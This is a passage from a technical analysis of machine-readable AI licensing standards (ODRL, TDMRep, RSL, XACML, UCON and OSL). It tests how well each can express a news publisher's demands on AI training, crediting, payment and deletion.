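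If a page's HTTP header refuses training but the linked policy allows it, the proposal suggests that the header could prevail. One of its sample policies puts a duty inside the list of constraints, which makes the file invalid JSON. This is an easy mistake to make in such a deeply nested format. TDMRep requires a crawler that cannot parse a policy to treat the licensing conditions as unknown, so in a real file this mistake would leave the work reserved but hide how to license it.

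The two W3C groups also represent training differently. In the AI vocabulary's example, training is the action and research is its purpose. In the TDMRep proposal, mining is the action and training is its purpose, so a publisher can't use the purpose field to specify research as well. A second purpose constraint would not help, because a rule applies only if all its constraints are satisfied, and Bonatti and colleagues treat each action as having a single purpose. TDMRep would need a combined term such as "training for research". A crawler that supported both vocabularies would still need a way to translate between them.

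### One policy, two decisions

Adding new words to ODRL does not settle what a whole policy means. ODRL explains its rules in English and has no complete formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every policy allows. A W3C community group is drafting one for evaluators, programs that take a policy, a request and a description of the relevant facts and determine whether the policy allows the request. The draft's section on the form of the evaluator's report is still marked "Pending to be written".

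The newspaper might try to shorten its policy by combining the two training permissions. This version permits training and requires payment if the purpose is commercial:

```json
"permission": [{
  "action": "ai:train",
  "duty": [{
    "action": "compensate",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "purpose",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": { "@id": "ai:commercial" }
    }]
  }]
}]
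```

If a university that has paid nothing asks to train a research model, an evaluator that follows the draft semantics allows it. The purpose is not commercial, so the duty to pay is inactive. Likewise, under the draft, a listener may play a song for free on a Tuesday if it costs five euros on Sundays.

An evaluator that follows the information model to the letter denies the university permission. Under the model, a duty is fulfilled if all its constraints are satisfied and someone has carried out its action. Here the constraint is not satisfied, so the duty remains unfulfilled and the permission does not apply. On this reading, even paying would not help the university, because its purpose would still not be commercial.

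The newspaper almost certainly intends the first reading. A note in the W3C's vocabulary supports that reading by describing constraints as determining whether a rule is active. Bonatti and colleagues, whose definitions follow the literal text, observe that some of the W3C's own examples also appear to rely on the first reading. But the published standard expressly takes precedence over the draft semantics, so a programmer could defend either decision. The longer policy avoids the dispute because its purpose constraints limit the permissions and not the duty, but an author has to know about the problem to avoid it.

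The longer policy has a different gap. If a hobbyist trains a model for fun, and the profile counts this as neither research nor commercial use, no rule in the policy applies. ODRL has no default for uses that a policy neither permits nor prohibits. Bonatti and colleagues provisionally refuse such uses and recommend a new property that would let the policy's author choose the default. The W3C group's draft instead makes the default an optional setting of the evaluator. Fornara (2026) calls the default "open" if it allows whatever the policy does not prohibit, and "closed" if it prohibits whatever the policy does not permit.

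A setting in the evaluator at least makes the choice explicit, but leaves it to whoever runs the software, which for a published web page is usually the AI company. The newspaper can protect itself by adding a prohibition on training for any other purpose. In the EU, a valid reservation would have a similar effect.

The meaning of a constraint can also depend on which part of a rule it is attached to. *Towards ODRL 3.0*, by Termont, Slabbinck and colleagues, gives the example of a band that prohibits downloads of its songs in the United States. The band could attach the location to the download, to the user or to the rule as a whole, and ODRL does not explain how the results differ. The rule might block people who are in the country, American citizens or downloads from American servers. The same problem arises with a rule that requires a licence for commercial use. If a company pays for a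 university's model, the university might need a licence if "commercial" describes the training, but might not if it describes the university.

### When a duty falls due

The third demand requires credit in every answer, but ODRL cannot clearly express "every". Bonatti and colleagues represent events as a trace, a series of states S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on in order of time, each of which lists what happened at that moment. A use in state Sᵢ complies with a permission under two conditions:

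1. The use matches the permission's action, target, parties and constraints.
2. For each duty, there is a state Sⱼ, with j ≤ i, in which someone fulfilled it.

If a chatbot credits the newspaper in its first answer but not in the next 999, all 1,000 answers comply, because the fulfilment in S₁ satisfies the second condition for every later state. Bonatti and colleagues point out that this rule suits a website where users register once, but not a pay-per-view service, and that ODRL cannot distinguish the two. A definition that required credit every time would have to match each answer with a separate credit.

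The same ambiguity affects payment. The Common Vocabulary's `unitOfCount` allows a fee to be multiplied by the number of users, and a profile could add "per answer" as a unit. This would help calculate the total, but would not specify whether the company must pay before each answer or at the end of the month.

Deletion at the end of a licence causes the opposite problem, because it falls due after the use. The second condition requires duties to be fulfilled by the time of the use, so a duty to delete later would block the permission from the start. The information model also refers to duties that a party has agreed to fulfil, which could mean that a promise is enough, but it does not define how a party makes one.

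The newspaper could instead make deletion an obligation of the whole policy, with a fixed date. A deadline counted from an event, such as "within thirty days of the end of the licence", is harder to express. The only operators recommended for `delayPeriod`, the vocabulary's term for a delay, are those for an exact or minimum wait, so the term suits "after thirty days" better than "within thirty days". Some usage-control languages express such deadlines in temporal logic. The ODRL group has been preparing its own profile for time, which W3C (2026) listed in January as close to review.

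Even with a fixed date, it is unclear how to treat late deletion. The information model states that a party technically cannot fulfil the duty once the date has passed, and that software developers should provide some way to relax the deadline. One evaluator might accept a late deletion together with the agreed fine, while another might report a permanent breach. When a duty is assigned to several parties, the standard also does not specify whether they must act jointly, each must act separately or only one must act. If a developer and its cloud provider both hold copies, one company's deletion might therefore satisfy the policy while the other's copy remains.

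An evaluator must also check whether a party fulfilled its duty. It relies on a "state of the world", a description of facts that can include payments. *ODRL Evaluator Demo* notes that ODRL has no mechanism to prove even that an evaluation took place at the stated time. In the W3C draft's example of a song that costs five euros, the payment need not mention the song or the policy, though the draft notes that such a reference would be useful. Without it, a company could count one payment towards two licences with the same price and rightsholder.

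### What counts as derived from an article

A rule against passing on an article's content through a second model has to cover that content in the article, in the first model, and then in the text that model generates. ODRL has some of the necessary parts. The action `derive` creates a new asset from an old one, `output` names the asset that an action creates, and `nextPolicy` sets terms for the next recipient. These work well for a translation, because a publisher can name the translated article as the output and attach a policy to it.

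They work less well for a model trained on millions of articles. The vocabulary describes whether a change is significant enough to produce a new asset as "subjective", and it gives no test for whether that asset derives from a particular source. A company computes an embedding from one identifiable passage, but the embedding contains none of the article's sentences. An answer may copy a paragraph or repeat a single fact. If one evaluator treats the model, embedding and answer as derived assets and another treats none of them as such, the publisher's rules will cover very different material.

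Publishers could define relations such as "trained on" and "embedding of" in their own vocabulary, but ODRL passes rules from a collection to its members only through the relation `partOf`. Termont and colleagues illustrate the problem with a recording that is both a remix and a cover of the same song. ODRL reduces both relations to `partOf` and loses the difference between them. They propose that each collection record which relation connects its members to the source. A publisher could then set one rule for models trained on its archive and another for answers that quote it. Someone would still have to record that a particular model belonged to the collection, and usually only the developer would know that it did.

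A publisher also cannot easily limit how much of an archive an agent may copy in total, because ODRL applies a rule about a collection to each item in it. The publisher cannot prohibit a combination of actions either, because ODRL splits a prohibition that lists two actions into two prohibitions. A newspaper might let an agent log in for a subscriber and copy a public article, but not want it to log in and then copy subscriber-only text. If the newspaper lists both actions in one prohibition, the agent may do neither.

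### Repairs and the case for profiles

Work on ODRL's semantics has also produced a proof and a test suite. Bonatti and colleagues use their definitions to prove that a program that decides requests and one that audits logs will never contradict each other about the same policy, if both are written correctly. Their first version leaves out terms that depend on past events, such as `count`, which a limit on bulk copying would need. Termont and colleagues find that the W3C group's draft describes the expected behaviour with examples but gives no algorithm. They point to a separate test suite of 68 cases, each with a policy, a set of facts and the expected result. Developers can run the suite to find where their evaluators disagree, even before the W3C finishes its semantics.

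The proposed successor, ODRL 3, would include many of these repairs. In a roadmap dated 21 July, Iannella (2026) lists a semantic model, rules for evaluating policies and a registry of vocabularies, and proposes a working group that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. Termont and colleagues want ODRL 3 to define where the value of each left operand comes from and what it describes. An evaluator could then determine whether "commercial" referred to the training or to the university, wherever the policy's author had placed the constraint.

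ODRL's core is small by design, and profiles are meant to fill such gaps. A profile can clearly add missing terms, and it can also fix some of the structural problems because it may define new kinds of rule and policy. For example, publishers could use one to define a duty that recurs with every answer, or a type of policy that forbids whatever it does not permit.

The reply is weaker on the open web, where publishers do not know who will read their policies. If a crawler does not recognise the newspaper's `news-ai` profile, the W3C requires it to stop processing the policy. This is safer than guessing, but it means the crawler cannot use even the rules written only in core terms. Termont and colleagues note that ODRL also gives software no standard way to declare which profiles it supports. They expect reliance on profiles to produce separate vocabularies and evaluators that cannot work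 together. A profile that defines a recurring duty in ordinary prose could also cause the same disputes as the core standard.

TDMRep avoids many of these disputes by restricting its policies to one action and no prohibitions. A policy therefore cannot contradict itself about that action, and the accompanying reservation covers uses that the policy does not mention. But publishers lose most of what makes ODRL attractive. A richer profile could work among publishers and AI companies that agreed on its definitions and tested their software against the same cases. They would have to negotiate much of what the standard leaves open, including whether a chatbot that has given credit once must give it again.

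## Licence offers: prices, credit and reporting in RSL

ODRL lets a publisher describe almost any deal, but it has no procedure for accepting one. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) has a much smaller vocabulary, but it adds prices and a way for crawlers to obtain a licence. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (2025) announced version 1.0 on 10 December, three months after the format's public launch. The committee consists of publishers and technology companies, so "official" is its own description.

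### From refusal to offer

The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a file format based on XML, a text format that labels data with nested tags. Each `<content>` element names a path or a file and contains at least one `<license>`. Each licence lists permitted and prohibited uses, and can also include payment terms, reporting terms and legal statements, such as a warranty that the publisher owns the rights.

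To refuse all AI uses, a publisher writes `<prohibits type="usage">ai-all</prohibits>`. To sell the same uses, it changes the prohibition to a permission and adds a payment element:

```xml
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-all</permits>
  <payment>
    <custom>/ai-licence-request</custom>
  </payment>
</license>
```

A licence without a payment element is free, so a publisher that wrote the permission and forgot the payment would give its content away.

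The publisher can also limit a licence to certain types of user. The type depends on who is responsible for the automated use, not on who reads the result. So a company that sells a homework chatbot to schools is probably a commercial user, even though pupils read the answers.

Country limits use two-letter codes such as `US` and `EU`, but the specification does not explain whose location counts. Suppose an American company uses a crawler in Ireland to copy an article, then uses the article to answer someone in Japan. A licence for `US EU` covers this if the company's or the crawler's location counts, but not if the reader's does.

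RSL has eight payment types, and the publisher can observe only some of the events that trigger them.

| Type | What the licensee owes | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| `purchase` | One payment | Both sides |
| `subscription` | Recurring payments for access | Both sides |
| `training` | A payment each time it trains on the content | The AI company |
| `crawl` | A payment for each crawl | Both sides |
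| `use` | A payment each time the content contributes to an AI output | The AI company |
| `contribution` | Money or help in kind, given in good faith | The giver and the recipient |
| `attribution` | Visible credit and a working link | Anyone who sees the answer |
| `free` | Nothing | Not applicable |

Each payment element has only one type, so a newspaper that wants both a fee and a link needs two payment elements or two licences. The specification does not settle whether a company must satisfy both or may choose the cheaper one.

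### How a crawler gets a licence

RSL's optional licensing protocol builds on OAuth 2.0, a common system for giving software limited access to a service. A crawler goes through five steps:

1. It finds a `License:` line in robots.txt with the address of the RSL file. A site can also announce the file in an HTTP header, a web page or an RSS feed, or embed the terms in a media file, and the crawler has to check all of these places.
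2. It reads the file. If the `<content>` element names a licence server, the crawler needs a token from that server, even for a free licence.
3. It sends the server its client name and password, the path it wants and the licence terms it is requesting.
4. The server compares the request with the publisher's terms and issues a token, a string of characters that proves the crawler has a licence.
5. The crawler requests the page with the header `Authorization: License`, followed by the token. The site checks the token, itself or through the licence server, and then delivers the page or returns an error, such as HTTP code 402, "Payment Required".

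The crawler gets its client name and password by registering with the server's operator. RSL does not standardise registration or billing, so a company would have to set up accounts with thousands of operators if every publisher ran its own server. Shared servers, which the payment company Supertab offers to run for publishers, can reduce this work. The file can also name a payment protocol that lets software pay during the exchange.

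Pay-per-crawl systems can use the same 402 response. Will Allen of Cloudflare said in December 2025 that the company's customers were sending over a billion of these responses a day. That figure counts requests for payment, whether or not the crawler paid.

A company may rely on an RSL file for 30 days before checking for changes, unless the publisher sets a different period with `max-age`. If a publisher raises its price on 1 December, a company that checked the day before can use the old terms until 30 December. A news site would do better to set `max-age="1"`. The company also has to recheck the `License:` line or other link that led it to the file, in case the publisher now links to a different file. But licence servers may issue tokens that never expire, and the specification does not define what happens to a token when the terms it was issued under change.

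### One month's bill

Suppose a news site charges $0.015 per crawl, the price in the specification's own example, and $0.002 per answer. This part of its file sets out both fees:

```xml
<content url="/news/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-index</permits>
    <payment type="crawl">
      <amount currency="USD">0.015</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
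    <payment type="use">
      <amount currency="USD">0.002</amount>
    </payment>
    <reporting type="audit"
               profile="urn:example:monthly-use"/>
  </license>
</content>
```

In November, an AI company crawls 200,000 pages for its index and its chatbot uses the site's articles in 1.2 million answers, so the company owes $5,400.

| Quantity | Number | Price | Owed | Who can count it |
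|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawls | 200,000 | $0.015 | $3,000 | The publisher and the AI company |
| Answers | 1,200,000 | $0.002 | $2,400 | Only the AI company |

The publisher can check the first amount against its server logs if the crawler identifies itself, but the two sides may disagree about what counts as a crawl. If 40,000 of the requests only checked whether a page had changed, the company could argue that it owes $600 less.

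The second amount is less certain. Under RSL, the company pays each time "the content" contributes to an output, and one answer may draw on several articles. If 1.2 million answers used 1.5 articles each on average, the company could count one use per answer and owe $2,400, or count each article separately and owe $3,600. If it counted per answer but reported only 900,000 answers, the publisher would lose $600 and have no count of its own to challenge the report with.

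A crawl fee alone would avoid this problem, but a company that stores pages would pay little. If the site has 10,000 articles, the company could fetch each one once for $150 in total and still produce all 1.2 million answers.

The `<reporting>` element requires the company to supply the missing figures. A publisher can require records of individual events (`telemetry`), information about the content's origin (`provenance`) or periodic totals (`audit`). The element names a profile that defines the report's fields and format, and a company that does not recognise the profile must treat the use as unlicensed. In the specification's example, the profile belongs to SPUR, the publishers' coalition. SPUR's framework calls on AI companies to track when they retrieve news content, cite it or use it as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). Such reports still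 depend on the company's own records.

### Terms that software cannot read

RSL files can refer to human-readable text in three ways, each with a different effect on what software can decide. One is the `<custom>` element, which gives the address of the publisher's own licensing page. That page may be just a contact form, so software can determine that it needs a licence, but a person has to find out what the licence costs and requires.

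A `<standard>` element identifies a licence that many publishers share, such as a Creative Commons licence or a collective agreement. Its value is a web address, which need not lead to any text. Software must treat the address as an opaque identifier and compare it character by character with those of the licences its operator has accepted. The operator's lawyers can therefore read a licence once, and its crawlers can recognise it on any site that uses it.

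This method requires publishers to copy the identifier exactly. A sample on RSL's home page, *The content rights standard for the Internet*, gives the address of Creative Commons' non-commercial licence without `licenses/`. A person would recognise the intended licence, but conforming software would treat the address as identifying a different one.

The `<terms>` element links to further legal conditions, but software considers only the terms in the XML when it works out the licence. If the XML permits retrieval and the linked page forbids storing articles for more than a day, the software would allow a company to keep an article longer, while a lawyer who had read both documents would not. The RSL Technical Steering Committee has published a set of default access terms that any site can use. This reduces the number of texts a company has to read, but software still doesn't take the linked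 terms into account.

### The ten demands in RSL

| Demand | Can RSL's own terms express it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | Yes | – |
| 2. Search without summaries | Yes | – |
| 3. Credit in answers | Yes | Where the credit must appear; how to combine it with a fee |
| 4. Research free, commercial training by licence | Partly, by type of user | A term for research |
| 5. Payment per crawl or per answer | Yes | Definitions of one crawl and one use |
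| 6. Deletion when a licence ends | No | A term for deletion |
| 7. No passing on | No | Rules for later recipients and for a second model |
| 8. Agents may read but not act | No | Words for logging in and buying; a limit on quantity |
| 9. Terms follow copies | Partly, inside files and marked sections of pages | A way to recognise a copy without its metadata |
| 10. Reports and later withdrawal | Reports, and withdrawal from future use | The effect on trained models |

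Publishers can put the sixth, seventh and eighth demands in a contract and link to it, but the contract would be no easier for a crawler to read than a sentence in their terms of service.

RSL is more useful on the ninth demand than TDMRep, which can embed a reservation only in EPUB and PDF files. RSL terms can also be embedded in images, audio and video, and one section of a web page can have its own terms. A newspaper could therefore mark a syndicated photograph with the picture agency's licence, though the agency would still depend on the newspaper to do it.

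RSL's recheck rule goes further on withdrawal than AIPREF, which fixes a preference when the crawler fetches the page. Read literally, the rule also applies to a company that keeps using a stored article in answers, because the company still relies on the licence. It would have to check the licence again after 30 days, or whatever period the publisher had set, and would then learn of any withdrawal.

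### Who uses RSL

More than 1,500 media organisations, brands and technology companies had endorsed RSL by the release of version 1.0, including The Associated Press, The Guardian and Vox Media. The RSL Collective, which negotiates licences on its members' behalf, is renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 press release in which the collective counted more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. These figures count supporters and participants, so they do not show how many sites have published an RSL file.

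John Boyden of the RSL collective said that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, three networks that deliver web pages, have signed up to validate crawlers with RSL (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*).

No major AI developer had publicly agreed to honour RSL terms or pay under them by mid-November 2026. None of the four companies behind the shared training opt-out appears among the featured supporters on RSL's home page. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, told Digiday in late 2025 that it would sign up publishers before approaching AI companies.

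The collective's first commercial licensee is Yahoo, for its AI search engine Scout. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, though Leeds would not disclose the amount. The collective divides the money among publishers. Each share depends on how the AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, according to an excerpt published by Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*.

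This deal is weak evidence that other AI companies will buy. Yahoo helped to write RSL and is a publisher as well as a search company. Scout's main model is Anthropic's Claude, which Yahoo does not develop, and Scout finds web sources through Microsoft's Bing, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). The deal also does not test RSL's machine-readable prices, because none of the eight payment types expresses a share of revenue. A publisher's file could only point to the collective agreement.

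AI companies pay some publishers, mostly through individual contracts. Rob Kelly, who tracks such agreements, had logged 99 by September 2026 and saw training becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

### Objections and replies

RSL does not oblige anyone to buy a licence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025) described it as largely a system of requests, because a bot can fetch a page without agreeing to its terms. Supporters answer that delivery networks can block crawlers that lack a token. Blocking makes the offer harder to ignore, but a company may be able to get the same article elsewhere. According to Abu-Fadel's *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (2026), SPUR's Alex Springer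 pointed out that scraping and grounding services such as Exa and Parallel offer free credits. Using these services takes much less time than negotiating a licence.

A legal duty to pay would be a stronger answer. In February 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an advertising trade body, published a draft American bill that treats unpaid scraping as unjust enrichment (Axios, *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping*, 2026). Some publishers are trying to create such a duty by contract. According to *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026), they have added search-only terms to their websites and plan to bill AI companies that scrape the sites and sue those that do not pay.

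Small sites also have little bargaining power, because an AI company barely notices if one of them refuses. Boyden said that compensation for the vast majority of publishers was "effectively zero". To address this, the collective offers AI companies one deal in place of 100,000. Publishers join for free, can leave after a month and may still sell their content separately. These terms make joining easy but weaken the collective's bargaining position, because an AI company could sign the largest publishers individually and leave the rest with little to withhold.

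Boyden called the market a $100 billion opportunity. The analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. But it based its calculation on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was a licensee when Yahoo signed. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, called the large deals outliers in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) and said that anyone who expected licensing to save publishers was "absolutely kidding themselves".

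Collective bargaining could also conflict with competition law, since thousands of competitors would be setting a price together. Crowell & Moring listed this among the legal risks. Publishers' right to sell separately reduces this risk, because a buyer that dislikes the collective's price can approach them one by one. Binding members more tightly would give small sites more leverage, but would also strengthen the antitrust case against the collective.

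## Access decisions and continuing control: XACML, UCON and OSL

An RSL licence server can decide in a fraction of a second whether a crawler may have a page, but many licence terms concern what the AI company does with that page over the following months. Computer scientists distinguish access control, which determines who may obtain data, from usage control, which also governs what the recipient does with it afterwards. In *Distributed Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006) considered the fundamentals of access control well understood, but not those of usage control.

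*On Obligations*, by Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, separates the conditions by time. A provision concerns the past or present, as in "the crawler has paid", so a server can check it before delivering a page. An obligation concerns the future, as in "the company will delete the page within 30 days". The publisher may never be able to observe whether the company complies with some obligations, such as a promise not to redistribute the data.

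### One crawler request in XACML

The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is a standard for access decisions in large organisations, where web servers, email and other systems would otherwise each need their own rules. OASIS, a standards consortium, published version 1.0 in 2003, version 3.0 in 2013, and the corrected text of version 3.0, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01*, in 2017.

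XACML policies refer to attributes, which are characteristics of the requester (called the subject), the resource, the action or the environment. A crawler's request for an article in a newspaper's archive could have these attributes:

| Category | Attribute | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Operator | Example AI | The crawler's licence token |
| Subject | End of licence | 31 December 2026 | The newspaper's licence database |
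| Resource | Section | Archive | The newspaper's content system |
| Action | Type | Fetch | The request |
| Action | Purpose | Retrieval | The crawler's own declaration |
| Environment | Date | 5 December 2026 | The server's clock |

OASIS describes the process in 14 steps, which come down to six here:

1. The newspaper writes its policies and makes them available to the policy decision point, the program that evaluates them.
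2. The crawler's request reaches the policy enforcement point, the program that guards the article. This can be part of a web server.
3. A program called the context handler translates the request into XACML's format and passes it to the decision point.
4. The decision point needs the licence's end date, which is not in the request. The context handler gets it from a policy information point, in this case the licence database.
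5. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a decision, which may include obligations.
6. The enforcement point carries out the obligations, then delivers the article or refuses.

OASIS's own example of a policy with one simple rule takes up 39 lines of XML. In plain notation, the newspaper's rule could read:

```
Effect:      Permit
Condition:   the licence covers retrieval
             and today's date is not after the licence's end
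Obligation:  on Permit, record the request
```

This separation lets a newspaper change its policy in one place and apply it at several enforcement points. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2025) proposes standard messages between the two kinds of program, so that developers can build either one without knowing how the other works. A delivery network could then control access to the pages by enforcing decisions made by the newspaper's own software.

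### Four possible decisions

The decision point returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate". "NotApplicable" means no policy or rule matched the request, and "Indeterminate" means the decision point could not decide, for example because of an error in the policy.

When the licence ends, the condition in the newspaper's rule becomes false, so the rule returns NotApplicable, not Deny. The result then depends on the enforcement point. A "deny-biased" one refuses the request because it requires a Permit. A "permit-biased" one delivers the article unless it receives a Deny, so a former licensee could continue to collect articles through it. XACML leaves the behaviour of a third kind, "base", undefined.

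The newspaper can prevent this with a second rule that denies every other request, provided that the policy's combining algorithm, which resolves conflicts between rules, lets a Permit override the denial. OASIS highly recommends such a default. ODRL has the same gap for uses that a policy does not mention, but XACML at least names the result, and the publisher runs the software that acts on it.

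OASIS also warns that many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission, which is risky because one page can have several valid addresses. A rule that denies `/archive/417` may not match `/%61rchive/417`, where `%61` stands for "a", even though the server may deliver the same article for both. The standard's security notes say that an enforcement point must refuse access unless it receives an explicit Permit, but the section they cite allows permit-biased enforcement points to grant access unless they receive an explicit Deny.

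A missing attribute can have a similar effect. Suppose the newspaper permits all requests from licensed crawlers except those that declare training as their purpose. If a crawler declares no purpose, the exception does not match and the crawler gets the article. If the newspaper marks the purpose attribute as required, a missing purpose makes the exception Indeterminate, so a deny-biased enforcement point can refuse the request.

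XACML passes the decidability test because its rules determine one result for a given policy and set of attribute values, but it can't establish that those values are true. A policy can require an attribute to come from a named issuer, so the newspaper can have its own licence server confirm a crawler's licence. But the only available source for the crawler's purpose is usually the company that operates it.

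### Why the guarantee ends at delivery

In XACML, an obligation is a task for the enforcement point. The enforcement point may grant access only if it understands every obligation that comes with the Permit and will carry it out. XACML also has "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore.

A newspaper could oblige its server to record a request, deduct a payment or watermark a file. An obligation to delete the article after 30 days would be unenforceable, because the enforcement point is on the newspaper's server and can't delete the copy on the AI company's server. The newspaper's server could at most send the instruction along with the article.

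XACML has no standard definitions of these tasks, so the policy writer and the operator of the enforcement point have to agree on them. The 2012 paper *On practical specification and enforcement of obligations* criticized XACML for treating obligations "largely as black boxes". It proposed representing each obligation as a state machine, which could move, for example, from "pending" to "fulfilled" when the system reported a deletion. The accompanying prototype, ExtXACML, lets developers add modules for new kinds of obligation. An AI company could use such a system internally, but its modules would still need to match the publisher's understanding of "delete".

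The publisher's own server can enforce part of most of the ten demands, but only until it delivers the content.

| Demand | What the publisher's server can enforce | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | Refusal of crawlers that it knows collect training data | Training on pages delivered for another purpose |
| 2. Search without summaries | Refusal of a separate AI crawler, if there is one | Summaries of pages delivered for search |
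| 3. Credit in answers | Nothing | The wording of each answer |
| 4. Research free, commercial training by licence | A check of the crawler's licence | A later change of purpose |
| 5. Payment per crawl or per answer | Payment before each crawl | The number of answers |
| 6. Deletion when a licence ends | Refusal of new requests after the end date | Stored copies |
| 7. No passing on | Nothing | Transfers to others and training on a model's output |
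| 8. Agents may read but not act | Refusal of logins, purchases and bulk requests from agents it recognises | Use of the pages an agent has read |
| 9. Terms follow copies | Nothing | Requests to other sites |
| 10. Reports and later withdrawal | A record of its own deliveries, and refusal of new requests | Later uses and existing copies |

The eighth demand does best because logins and purchases take place on the publisher's own systems.

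OASIS is preparing a successor to XACML 3.0. Its draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), dated 18 February, separates the general model from its XML format. A companion draft, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), provides the XML format, and *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026) provides one in JSON, which web developers use more often. The new model is simpler in places but still has no standard definitions of obligation tasks.

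### Checks during use: the UCON model

In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed that software should keep checking a permission while someone is using it. The letters ABC in their usage control (UCON) model stand for its three kinds of test: authorisations, obligations and conditions. For example, an AI company might pay to search a newspaper's archive over a live connection. An authorisation would test an attribute of the company or the content, such as whether the company has credit left. An obligation would test whether the company has taken an action required before or during use, such as agreeing to supply usage logs. A condition would test the surroundings, such as whether the newspaper's servers are overloaded.

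If the newspaper cancels the company's licence at noon, an ongoing authorisation can end the connection immediately. Under XACML, the cancellation takes effect only when the enforcement point next requests a decision.

Attributes can also change as a result of use. If a company has prepaid for 500 articles, the software starts its credit at 500, subtracts one after each delivery and refuses the 501st request. Updates can also happen before or during use. Such updates are a practical way to charge for crawls or limit bulk copying, as long as the content remains on the publisher's server.

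Park and Sandhu use these choices to classify their models. Each of the three tests can take place before or during use, and attributes can stay fixed or change at one of three times, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. They exclude eight. In six of these, a condition would change an attribute, which their definition of conditions does not allow. The other two would update attributes during use but have no test at that stage to take the change into account. Real systems would often combine several of the remaining 16 models.

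UCON can also apply after delivery, but only if the recipient's computers run a monitor that the provider trusts. Park and Sandhu mention two projects of the time, Microsoft's Palladium and the Intel-led Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, that aimed to make such monitors possible on customers' machines. Both had raised serious concerns about security and privacy. An AI company would need trusted monitors in its storage, index and training systems. It has little reason to accept them from a publisher whose pages it can already read for free, though it might accept them as part of a valuable licence.

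Even with such a monitor, UCON does not cover deletion. It runs its tests only when someone requests or continues a use, so nothing triggers a check if nobody opens an article on the thirtieth day. In *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control*, Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues give deletion after 30 days as an example of a requirement that UCON mechanisms cannot enforce. Park and Sandhu's core models also exclude duties not tied to a particular use, such as a monthly report, so they do not cover most of the tenth demand either.

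A UCON monitor could block access to the article after the thirtieth day. The file would remain on the disk, but the company could not use it if the monitor controlled every way to open it. That may satisfy a publisher that only wants to keep old articles out of answers, but one that fears theft or a leak would still want the file deleted.

### Obligations as formulas: OSL

Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues designed the Obligation Specification Language (OSL) for conditions on what a recipient does after receiving data. They based it on interviews with public administrations, health care providers, military organisations and companies, from which they identified two kinds of obligation. A usage restriction forbids a use in certain circumstances, such as printing a document more than 20 days after receiving it. An action requirement requires the recipient to do something, such as delete a file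 or notify its owner. OSL can express limits on time, number and purpose, but it does not fully cover conditions about the recipient's surroundings, such as location.

The word "obligation" therefore means something different in each formalism. In XACML, it is something the publisher's server must do. In UCON, it is an action that someone must take before or during a use. In OSL, it is any condition on the recipient's later conduct, including a prohibition.

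OSL takes its operators from temporal logic, which is a way of making precise statements about the order and timing of events. A policy applies to a trace, a record of the events that happen at each step of time. The sixth demand, in the form "after each retrieval, deletion within 30 days", becomes this formula, with OSL's notation for events shortened:

```
always(
  implies(
    retrieve(article-417),
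    within(30, delete(article-417))
  )
)
```

Suppose each step lasts one day. `within(30, X)` is true on day *t* if X happens on any of the days *t*, *t* + 1, …, *t* + 29. `implies` links this deadline to a retrieval, and `always` applies the rule on every day of the trace. If the company retrieves the article on day 0, it must delete the file no later than day 29 to comply.

A publisher that wants the period to start when the licence ends can replace `retrieve(article-417)` with an event for the licence's end. ODRL has no clear way to state that deadline. But the formula requires an act of deletion rather than the absence of a copy, so a company that deleted the file a week before its licence ended would violate the revised formula unless it deleted the file again.

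The length of a step also matters, because OSL does not record the order of events within a step. With one-day steps, the company could delete the file on the morning of day 29 and retrieve it again that afternoon. The deletion would satisfy the formula for both retrievals, because `within` includes the current day. By repeating this every 29 days, the company could have the article almost continuously without breaking the rule. The publisher could use shorter steps, or write `after(1, within(29, …))`, which counts only deletions from the next day onwards.

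OSL can also set a single limit on copying across a whole archive, which is difficult in ODRL. An event in an OSL formula matches any event with the same name and at least the same details. If a formula limits `copy(archive: news)` to 1,000 occurrences, each copy of any article in that archive counts towards the limit.

The formulas still depend on what their events mean. OSL does not define what "delete" does on a real system, and Hilty and colleagues acknowledge that vendors usually connect events to system operations in ways that others can't see. One company might overwrite the file while another only removes it from an index, and both would record the same event.

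### The embedding that survives

The formula names one object, article 417, but an AI company will usually create other objects from the article. In this example, the company computes an embedding of the article for its search software and stores it as `vector-93`.

| Day | Event | Stored objects that come from the article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Retrieve `article-417` | `article-417` |
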